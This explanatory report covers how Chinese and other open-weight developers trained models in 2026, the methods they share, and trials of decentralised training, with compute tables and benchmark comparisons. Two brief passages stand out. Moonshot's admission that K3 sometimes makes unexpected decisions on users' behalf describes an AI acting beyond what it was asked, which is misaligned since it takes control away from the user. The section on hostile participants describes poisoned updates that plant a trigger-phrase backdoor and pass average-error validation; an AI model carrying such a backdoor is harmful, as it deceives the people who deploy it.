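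Training compute depends on the active parameters, so V4 Pro takes about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 49 billion parameters. The inactive parameters still take up memory, but they let the model store more knowledge. V4 Flash, a smaller version with 284 billion parameters, almost equals V4 Pro on a school mathematics contest but scores 34% on a test of factual recall, compared with 58% for V4 Pro.

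| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pre-training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
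| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.78 trillion | 104.2 billion | 15.5–33 trillion (assumed) | 1–2 × 10²⁵ |

The estimates use the rule of six FLOP per active parameter per token and leave out reinforcement learning. The lower figure for K3 assumes it was trained on as much text as Moonshot used for K2, and the higher figure assumes as much as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's pre-training compute tripled in 16 months, or grew about 2.2-fold a year. That is less than half the pace at the frontier, so DeepSeek must have relied heavily on better methods to stay close. Moonshot's pre-training compute grew three- to sevenfold in a year.

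Even K3's pre-training probably used little compute by frontier standards. If frontier runs have grown fivefold a year since OpenAI's o1, a frontier run in July 2026 would have used 40 to 80 times as much compute as K3's pre-training. With efficiency rising tenfold a year, the lag formula predicts that a gap of that size would put K3 about a year behind, but public indices put it only about three months behind. The estimate of o1's compute is speculative, so frontier runs may be smaller than this. If they are not, much of K3's capability comes from reinforcement learning, good methods or other companies' models.

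### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million figure

In its report on V3, DeepSeek stated that training took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million. After DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3, many commentators took this to be the whole cost of catching up with OpenAI. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

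DeepSeek had written in the same report that the figure covered only the official training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, which would have cost about $61 million at roughly $30,000 each. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later gave for R1 can be misread in the same way, because it covers only the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

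The V3 figure is believable for the final run, though. Doing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million chip-hours requires about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second from each chip. That is a third of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a rate that well-run clusters achieve. The fairest comparison is with another company's final run, and Meta reported 11 times as many chip-hours, 30.8 million, for Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the difference is because Llama is an ordinary network in which all 405 billion parameters are active.

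The figure also does not show that Chinese models in general are cheap. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens.

Some of V3's savings came from low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. The 8-bit numbers need half the memory, and the H800 can multiply them twice as fast. For V4, DeepSeek used 4 bits for the experts' weights. Rounding a finished model that coarsely can damage it, so DeepSeek rounded the weights during post-training. It kept a precise copy of the weights, ran the model on a rounded version and applied the training updates to the precise copy, so the model learned to work despite the rounding. Current chips are no faster with this mix of 4-bit and 8-bit numbers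 than with 8-bit numbers alone, so for now the 4-bit weights mostly save memory.

### Reinforcement learning without a value model

DeepSeek also reduced the memory and compute needed for reinforcement learning. The older standard method trains a second network, called a value model, to predict how well the main model will score, and then reinforces outputs that score better than predicted. The value model is often as large as the main one, so using it takes a lot of extra memory and compute.

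Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for R1, needs no value model. The main model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's score r with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

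For V4, DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and agent work, then merged more than ten of them into one model. During the merging, the combined model writes its own answers, and the relevant specialist supplies its full probabilities for every next token. This is distillation in the strict sense, but from DeepSeek's own models. Moonshot did much the same for K3 with nine specialists, one for each combination of three fields and three levels of reasoning effort.

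### Making long texts affordable

Models that work on long tasks must refer back to hundreds of thousands of earlier tokens. For every token, each attention layer stores a key, which later tokens use to find it, and a value, which holds its content. These keys and values make up the key-value cache, which grows as the text gets longer.

DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), from 2024, stores one compressed list of numbers per token and rebuilds the keys and values from it when needed. codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* calculates the saving for a network of K3's dimensions. An ordinary layer would store 49,152 bytes per token, more than 42 times the 1,152 bytes an MLA layer would store. For a million tokens across K3's 93 layers, MLA would reduce the total from 4.6 terabytes to 107 gigabytes.

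In V4, DeepSeek compressed across tokens as well. About half of the layers merge every four tokens into one entry and then read only the 1,024 entries that seem most relevant. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and read all the entries, fewer than 8,000 for a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. At a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computing per token as V3.2 and 10% as much cache.

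Savings like these help with training too, because a developer short of chips gets more reinforcement-learning attempts out of each one.

During V4's pre-training, DeepSeek saw repeated loss spikes, sudden jumps in the model's error that can ruin a run. It traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It addressed the spikes by choosing experts using a slightly older copy of the network and by capping the extreme values. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why either remedy works.

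DeepSeek used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train V4 Flash, roughly three-quarters of V3's total. Before post-training, V4 Flash beat V3.2, which is the same size as V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests, though it did worse on one coding test and on the MATH problem set. DeepSeek's training became more efficient, but the gain looks modest. V4's larger gains were in the cost of running the model.

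### Moonshot

Moonshot started with a design close to DeepSeek's. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Moonshot trained on H800s. In notes titled *Read on Kimi-K2*, the engineer jianyuh (2025) compares K2's 384 experts with DeepSeek-V3's 256. Moonshot had found that adding experts kept reducing the model's error even with the same amount of computing.

Moonshot's main contribution with K2 was to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights in response to its mistakes. The usual optimiser, AdamW, adjusts each weight separately. Moonshot used Muon, which adjusts a whole table of weights together and evens out the size of the change in different directions, so that a few patterns don't dominate. In Moonshot's experiments, Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW. Training large models with Muon could become unstable, so Moonshot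 added a limit on attention scores, and trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike.

K3 departs further from DeepSeek's work. In 69 of its 93 layers, Moonshot replaced the growing cache with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), whose memory stays the same size however long the text gets. Each part of a layer keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers. For every new token, the model weakens the old contents slightly, erases what it had stored under a similar key and writes in the new entry. A table of fixed size can't return an exact detail from a million tokens earlier, so the other 24 layers use MLA. By codepointer's figures, this mixture needs about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 107 for MLA alone.

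Moonshot had tried this design in October 2025 on Kimi Linear, a model with 48 billion parameters. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) notes that K3 uses the same pattern of layers and is 58 times as large. In this case, a small experiment was enough to justify a very large run, despite the worry that followers can't afford to find out which methods work at scale.

Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), reports an overall gain in scaling efficiency of about 2.5-fold over K2. The gain took a year, which is close to the usual estimate of threefold a year for pre-training methods across the field. Moonshot also reports that an early version of K3 did most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip code late in development.

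genaiassembling, in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, summarises Moonshot's reasons for building so large a model. Open-weight developers had improved reinforcement learning quickly, but most of their base models had stayed at around a trillion parameters. Moonshot argued that if everyone kept applying better post-training to bases of the same size, open models would converge with one another while the best closed models pulled away.

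The November update, K3.1 Pro, changed the attention layers again. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Moonshot kept the KDA layers and replaced the 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a small component selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each new token to attend to. In a million-token text, that is about 0.2% of the tokens.

### Z.ai

Z.ai has concentrated on post-training. It roughly doubled the size of its base model for *GLM-5* (2026), from 355 billion to 744 billion parameters, and raised the training text from 23 trillion to 28.5 trillion tokens. But the base model has stayed about the same size since then, including in GLM-5.4 in November.

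For GLM-5, Z.ai developed asynchronous reinforcement learning for agents, in which the model learns from attempts at a task as they finish. Some attempts at a long task take minutes and others take hours, so waiting for the slowest would leave many chips idle. *GLM-5.2* (2026) describes a change to attention in which groups of four layers share one component for choosing relevant tokens. This reduces computation per token by a factor of 2.9 at a context length of a million tokens.

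GLM-5.3 is the clearest example of what post-training can add. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, released two months earlier, and Z.ai writes in the model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "every gain comes from post-training". Its score rose from 46 to 67 on the software engineering test DeepSWE and from 24 to 54 on the browser-attack test ExploitBench. Z.ai says the model's cyber skills developed faster than expected. A developer with a good base model can therefore improve it quickly without another large pre-training run. The model card doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model's own practice and how much from examples by stronger models.

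The reports are less informative about hardware. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend, and DeepSeek tested a key piece of V4's software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. Moonshot mentions Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, in its notes on benchmarks. The Z.ai and DeepSeek work is mainly about running models and Moonshot's note is about testing them, so none of it shows which chips the developers used for the main training.

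### What passes between the labs

The three companies compete for the same customers but freely use one another's inventions. The clearest example is GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller model from Z.ai. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* identifies Moonshot's KDA in 34 of the model's layers and DeepSeek's two attention methods in another 11. The model also uses DeepSeek's hyper-connections, which widen the path that carries information from layer to layer.

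| Method | Published by | Later models that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | Kimi K2 and K3, GLM-5, A.X K1 and K2 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek | GLM-5, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek | GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot | GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Muon | Keller Jordan and colleagues, then Moonshot at scale | Kimi K2 and K3, GLM-5, DeepSeek V4 |
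| Capping of extreme values in expert layers | OpenAI, among others | DeepSeek V4 |

The entries for GLM-5 rely partly on a secondary summary, *Inside GLM-5* by Old Zhang's AI Learning. Most of the other entries come from the developers' own documentation. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot describes K2's design as "similar to DeepSeek-V3", and DeepSeek credits both Jordan and Moonshot for Muon.

Developers also improve what they borrow. A router tends to favour a few experts, which get most of the training while others learn nothing. In V3, DeepSeek added a correction to each expert's router score and raised or lowered it by a fixed step, depending on how much of the input the expert was receiving. With K3's 896 experts, fixed steps either overshoot or take too long, so Moonshot calculates the right correction directly from the router's scores. DeepSeek took Muon from Moonshot but left out Moonshot's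 limit on attention scores, because V4's design already kept them from growing too large.

Z.ai risked a training run on KDA, a method developed by its competitor Moonshot. This is better evidence for KDA than Moonshot's own benchmarks, because Z.ai had nothing to gain from promoting Moonshot's work.

The exchange has always included work from outside China. Jordan published Muon in the United States. DeepSeek followed OpenAI's open-weight work in capping extreme values, and its method for merging specialists draws partly on work by Thinking Machines. Raschka finds that K3 compresses its expert layers in essentially the same way as Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Both DeepSeek and Moonshot run their agents' practice tasks on Firecracker, software that Amazon wrote for its cloud.

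Some of the best-documented borrowing from the Chinese labs is in South Korea. SK Telecom built a model with 519 billion parameters in about four months with government support, and the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) lists DeepSeek's MLA among its components. For the next version, its engineers used Moonshot's published findings to help choose the number of attention heads, the parallel units within a layer (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). This let them skip some experiments that Moonshot had already run. They had 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days, enough for roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, which is about what DeepSeek used for V3. A newcomer with a modest cluster can now attempt a training run on the scale that surprised the industry in early 2025.

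*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models separate from Kimi. The two largest follow DeepSeek's expert design, and three others copy their dimensions from Alibaba's Qwen3. There is less evidence about companies in the United States and Europe. The American start-up Arcee cites Muon and two of Moonshot's papers in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). The citations show that its engineers read this work, but not how much of it they used. In Europe, researchers partly funded through OpenEuroLLM, a European Union project, extended Moonshot's attention method in *Complex KDA* (2026).

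Improvements can also flow back. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026), a study from the bank JPMorganChase, changed a few lines of Muon and reached the same error in about 30% fewer steps. The largest model tested had under a billion parameters, so the saving may not hold at K3's scale.

Sharing code is the strongest form of collaboration that already exists among developers outside the leading labs, and they share a good deal of it. Moonshot released its attention code, its software for spreading experts across chips and its system for running agents safely in isolation. *Kimi K3*, an independent inventory by Diogenes, lists six such repositories, all under permissive licences.

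DeepSeek describes the 32 trillion tokens in V4's training data only by broad category, such as web pages, code and scientific papers. Moonshot did not disclose K3's training datasets at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Moonshot created 51.2 million isolated environments while training and testing K3, and anyone can now run the software that managed them. But the software is of limited use without the tasks and their automatic checks, which each company mostly builds or buys for itself.

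Frontier developers can also read these reports, so shared methods narrow the gap only where the leaders didn't already have something as good. Most of the methods these labs have shared make models cheaper to train or run. According to Raschka, only one of K3's new design components, which lets layers directly use the outputs of much earlier layers, is meant to improve results rather than efficiency, and it improves them slightly while adding about 4% to training costs. The reports are therefore strong evidence that these labs are good at improving efficiency, but they offer less evidence about whether the labs could find the next change as large as reasoning models.

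### How the developers rate their own models

The companies are fairly open about being behind. DeepSeek judged V4 Pro slightly worse at reasoning than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and put it "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. CAISI estimated the gap at eight months, but its estimate covered more kinds of task.

DeepSeek also tested V4 Pro on 30 coding tasks from its engineers' own work. V4 Pro passed 67% and Claude Opus 4.5, a model five months older, passed 70%, a difference of one task. When DeepSeek asked 85 of its developers and researchers whether V4 Pro was ready to be their main coding model, 52% said yes and 39% leaned towards yes. Respondents complained of trivial mistakes and misread instructions. Staff are not neutral judges of their own product, but these complaints suggest that they answered seriously.

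Moonshot wrote that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". It warned that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions on a user's behalf, and attributed this to training on long, difficult tasks.

Admissions like these make the reports more credible, but the companies still choose the tests and often run them. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, Moonshot reported 42% for K3 and 35% for Claude Fable 5. It disclosed in a footnote that Fable had hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered Fable's score. Z.ai removed some anti-cheating checks from two benchmarks because the checks rejected valid work, and had a language model inspect the solutions instead. Both choices are defensible, but they make the results harder to compare with anyone else's.

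The 2.5-fold efficiency gain is even harder to check. Moonshot measured K3 against its own earlier model, and the figure reflects both a new design and better data. Outsiders can inspect the design, but without the data they can't repeat the comparison or tell how much each change contributed.

The undisclosed training data could also include answers distilled from frontier models. Before any reinforcement learning, DeepSeek trained each V4 specialist on examples it calls "high-quality" and specific to the field, and a stronger model's answers would help most at that stage. The original methods in these reports show that the developers do much more than copy, but a company can invent a better attention layer and still train its model on Claude's answers. The Allen Institute publishes the post-training data for its OLMo models, so anyone can see which teacher models it used. If DeepSeek, Moonshot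 and Z.ai did the same, outsiders could look directly for the frontier models' contribution.

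## Trials of training with pooled computers

Developers outside the leading labs share many of their methods, but each still trains on its own chips. Pooled training would let them combine those chips over the internet to train one model.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, many groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they exchange their adjustments to the model to keep the copies identical. Inside a data centre, this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

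For a model with 72 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, one full exchange is 144 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send at 1 gigabit per second. In Covenant-72B, a run in which participants trained a model of this size over the internet, each step of calculation took about 40 seconds. If they had exchanged everything after each step, their chips would have been busy about 3% of the time.

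Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

### How DiLoCo cuts the traffic

Most pooled runs use some version of a method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. The sites exchange results rarely, and each round has five steps:

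1. Every site starts with the same weights, θ, and its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for H steps, often hundreds, with an ordinary optimiser.
3. Each site m subtracts its new weights from the old ones and sends only the net change, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. An outer optimiser averages these changes and applies the result to the shared model. It also carries over part of the change from earlier rounds, so movements that recur build up and those that cancel out fade.
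5. Every site downloads the updated model and starts the next round.

In the original experiment, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters, communicating 500 times less often than in ordinary training. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 from ordinary training with the same compute and time. Ordinary training with smaller batches and more steps reached 14.72 but took eight times as long.

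The method can lower quality because the sites' copies of the model diverge while they train separately. In *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured this effect at several model sizes, with 30 training steps between exchanges. With eight sites, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training for a model with 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training with two sites and 0.3% higher with four.

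The loss in quality from splitting training across sites shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the compute. If the same trend held up to 10,000 sites, the same result would take six times as much compute, though no one has tested anything close to that number.

Home internet connections are too slow even when computers exchange updates less often. In a simulation by Charles and colleagues, ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 needed links of 324 gigabits per second to keep chips busy half the time. DiLoCo with 300 steps between exchanges needed 1.7 gigabits per second. A company can buy such a link between data centres, but it is almost 30 times as fast as a typical home upload.

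Compression reduces the traffic further. In Covenant-72B, participants sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits at full precision to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Each participant saved what it had left out and added it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

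### The runs so far

Three organisations trained the best-known pooled models across the internet. Prime Intellect, a start-up, trained INTELLECT-1, Nous Research trained Consilience, and Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these runs as the largest of its kind and compares all three models with two trained in ordinary clusters. MMLU is an older multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

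| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Participants | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites | 6 × 10²² | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants only | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | At least 70, about 17 at a time | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1% |
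| LLM360 K2 | In one cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One developer | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | In one cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | One developer | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B used little more than half the compute of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and performs about as well. It scores higher on MMLU but lower on some tests of common sense. The comparison suggests that any loss of quality from pooling was modest, but it doesn't isolate that effect because training data had improved since Llama 2.

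The run also kept its chips busy about 94.5% of the time, compared with 82% for the much smaller INTELLECT-1, because participants trained alone for 20 minutes between 70-second exchanges of results.

Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of at most 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these don't fit their other figures. With 20 participants, each would have to download about 37 gigabytes per round in 70 seconds, which takes more than 4 gigabits per second. The speeds make sense if they are in megabytes per second, but then participants needed connections of the kind found in data centres.

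Participants certainly needed data-centre hardware, because each had to hold the whole model, which took at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. At the same ratio of chips to model size, a model the size of Kimi K3 would need about 300 chips per participant. Pluralis, another company in the field, avoids this by splitting a model's layers between machines, so no machine has to hold the whole model. It has trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way, and another with 7.5 billion on a network of volunteers.

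Pooling produced a model that its typical participant couldn't have trained alone. On that participant's eight B200s, the run would have taken about three and a half years instead of roughly 80 days. But the group had only about 135 of these chips working at a time, while SK Telecom used 512 to train A.X K2.

Covenant-72B also performed far below the best open-weight models. After fine-tuning, it scored 40.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Kimi K2 Thinking had scored 89.3% in CAISI's tests a few months earlier.

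### Linked data centres

Large companies can use the same methods between their own sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes this from community training over the internet, which nobody controls centrally. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Google's newer version of the method, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026), also lets sites train without waiting for one another. A central program merges whatever changes have arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, training split across eight independent groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue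 without the failed chips. In real training runs, models of up to 9 billion parameters matched conventionally trained ones.

They also combined two generations of Google's chips without reducing the model's quality, even though the slowest chips ran 18% behind the fastest. This weakens the objection that a run mixing Nvidia and Huawei chips would have to wait for the slower ones, but those chips would differ much more in speed.

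Frontier developers also benefit from these methods. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that limits on power and cooling are already forcing the largest clusters to spread across multiple data centres. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical training run across a dozen sites using a total of 10 gigawatts. If small developers can link 20 small sites and Google can link several enormous ones, the compute gap between them stays about the same.

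### Reinforcement learning on scattered machines

Reinforcement learning suits slow connections better than pre-training does. Much of the work is generating attempts at tasks, which machines can do without exchanging data until they finish. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is only about 40 kilobytes of text. A central group of chips can collect the attempts, update the model and periodically send out new weights. Meanwhile, the machines can keep working with a copy two to five updates old.

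Prime Intellect used pooled computers to train INTELLECT-2. It started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and used more than 800 machines to generate attempts at problems, according to Epoch AI. These machines did four times as much computing as the ones that updated the model, partly because Prime Intellect threw away groups of attempts that had all succeeded or all failed, since the model learns nothing from them.

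Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, with a larger run of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It did this in a centralised setting, so the run isn't evidence that pooled training works at that scale.

Each small machine must also either hold the whole model or share it with others. BigScience's *Petals* splits models between volunteers' computers and generates up to 6 tokens a second with Llama 2 70B. At that speed, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes almost half an hour. A network could run many attempts at once, but long tasks, where followers most need to improve, would still be very slow.

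The more promising approach is to start from the best open-weight model and pool computers only for reinforcement learning. Z.ai's gains with GLM-5.3 show that reinforcement learning can still improve a good base model. Participants would need machines large enough to run a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. They would also need training tasks and ways to check the results, which extra chips wouldn't supply.

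### Unreliable and hostile participants

Participants could still leave, cheat or sabotage a run even with faster connections. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience limited this risk by admitting only approved participants. Covenant-72B let anyone join, so it needed a way to check participants' work.

In each round, a program called a validator sampled some of the participants and tested the model on small batches of text with and without each participant's changes. Participants scored well if their changes reduced the model's error. They got a negative score if their changes helped more on random text than on their assigned text, since this suggested that they had copied someone else's work. The system also scaled down unusually large changes so that no participant could dominate the average.

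On average, 24.4 participants submitted changes in each round, and the system used changes from 16.9 of them. Some of the others were kept as spares to replace anyone who left. Even so, participation fell enough midway that the developers had to extend the training schedule. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* tests another way to cope with slow or absent sites, which lets the copies of the model agree only approximately. It was tested on models of up to about a billion parameters.

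Deliberate sabotage is harder to detect than laziness. Someone could submit changes that improve the model on ordinary text but also train it to misbehave when a rare phrase appears in its input. Such changes could pass a test that measures only average error. A group of known companies would face less of this risk than an open network, because it could exclude or sue a member that cheated.

### Who would pay

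Covenant-72B used less than 1/2,000 of the compute of a current frontier run, if frontier runs have reached about 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI found that the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doubts that pooled training can keep growing that fast for long enough. It expects the technical problems to be solvable, but does not expect anyone to gather enough compute this decade. In late 2025 it estimated that the largest active network, which trained Covenant-72B, had about 300 times less throughput than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and timings in the training run's report imply that the gap was closer to 4,000 times.

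Two older networks suggest how large such projects can get. Folding@home, which used volunteers' computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have done about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network has about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If frontier runs grow fivefold a year, they will pass that level around mid-2027.

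Folding@home relied on goodwill, while Bitcoin miners receive coins they can sell, which probably explains most of the difference in size between the two networks. Covenant-72B also rewarded participants, through the Bittensor blockchain. But renting enough B300 chips for 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2 billion at late November's price, not counting experiments. If the weights are then free to download, people who contributed nothing can use the model too, and contributors have little to sell.

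### Merging, routing and consortia

Developers could also combine finished models. The simplest way is to average their weights, but this generally works only for models that have the same design and started from the same weights. Otherwise, weights in the same position can have unrelated functions in the two networks, which is why Kimi and GLM models can't be averaged. Even for copies of one model, Douillard and colleagues consider a single merge at the end of training worse than regular exchanges during it.

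Distillation is more flexible. A developer could distill several companies' open-weight models into one, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their own specialist models. Teacher models that divide text into different tokens from the student's would be harder to use, because the student can't be trained directly on their probabilities.

Routing, or sending each task to the model that is best at it, needs no training. Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, tested 26 models on 50 security tasks that involved reading a report about an attack and writing a rule to detect it. No model was best at every stage of these tasks, so they suggest giving each stage to a different model.

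Z.ai's GLM-5.3-flash had the highest overall score, 0.74 out of 1, ahead of every closed model in the comparison. Judging by the models' scores, using the best open-weight model at each stage would add only about 0.02, excluding one part of the last stage that has no separate published score. Two versions of GLM-5.3-flash's own result differed by more than that.

The gain can be larger when models have different strengths. Amazon's Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro each won one of two coding tests. A perfect router would average 64.4 across both, compared with 61.0 for Kimi alone, so a group can outperform its best member in this narrow sense. But routing can't supply an ability that every member lacks. On Amazon's very long tasks, where Kimi was far behind Claude Fable 5.2, a router would help only if another open model did much better than Kimi.

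Consortia avoid the bandwidth problem by bringing many people's work to one large computer. In September 2026, Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori donated the compute (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). Anyone can follow the run as it happens. Training on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B took.

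Governments can provide the computers instead. Simpson (2026) describes pre-training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public machines in the European Union in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*. Such projects show that public bodies and donors can support training at the scale of DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. But they remain small next to those of the best single companies. Moonshot probably used four to eight times as much compute to pre-train Kimi K3 as Marin needs for its entire run.

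## Who publishes strong models and whether they will continue

The strongest open-weight models come from companies, any of which can stop publishing when it no longer suits them. If Moonshot kept its next model closed, it could still reach the frontier, but other developers would lose a model to build on and learn from.

Without the Chinese releases, the open-weight lag in Raschka's December figures would have been about six months (the lag for Amazon's Ergo) instead of three. It might have been even longer, because some American developers build on Chinese models. If those releases stopped, weights that are already public would stay public but fall further behind the frontier.

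### Meta, Baidu and Alibaba

In July 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" that open models protect users' privacy, that wide scrutiny makes them safer and that outside developers would improve Meta's own models. Epoch AI recounts subsequent reports that Meta was discussing whether to drop the open-weight Llama 4 Behemoth in favour of a closed model. According to later reports, Meta was keeping its next generation closed too, though by April 2026 it planned to offer open versions "eventually".

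Meta released Muse Spark that month as a closed model. By December it had released an open-weight version, Muse Spark Open, which scored less than half what Kimi K3.1 Pro did on Amazon's hidden software tasks. Meta has kept its promise, but other developers gain little from a model so far behind the best one they can already download.

Baidu had been committed to closed models, but after DeepSeek published R1, it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 and named DeepSeek as one of its reasons. A closed model is hard to sell when a better one is free. Alibaba, by contrast, has recently shown signs of moving towards closed releases, according to Epoch AI.

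Baidu fits the pattern of companies publishing when they are behind and stopping once they have something to sell, but Meta moved towards closed models when its open ones were losing ground. Epoch AI lists government strategy, chief executives' beliefs and business incentives as influences on whether companies publish, and any of these can change within a year.

### Publishers outside China

Amazon tested most of the main open-weight models when it released Ergo on 1 December. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed at the first attempt.

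| Model | Developer | Amazon's hidden software tasks | DeepSWE (public) | Amazon's hidden very long tasks | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 58.6 | 77.9 | 13.1 | Investors and customers |
| Ergo | Amazon | 65.4 | 74.2 | 20.5 | Parent company |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 51.3 | 67.3 | 6.0 | Investors |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | 39.4 | 59.1 | 7.5 | Investors and customers |
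| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 28.1 | 56.6 | 1.2 | Parent company |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | Parent company |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Anthropic | 78.7 | 75.2 | 72.6 | Investors and customers |

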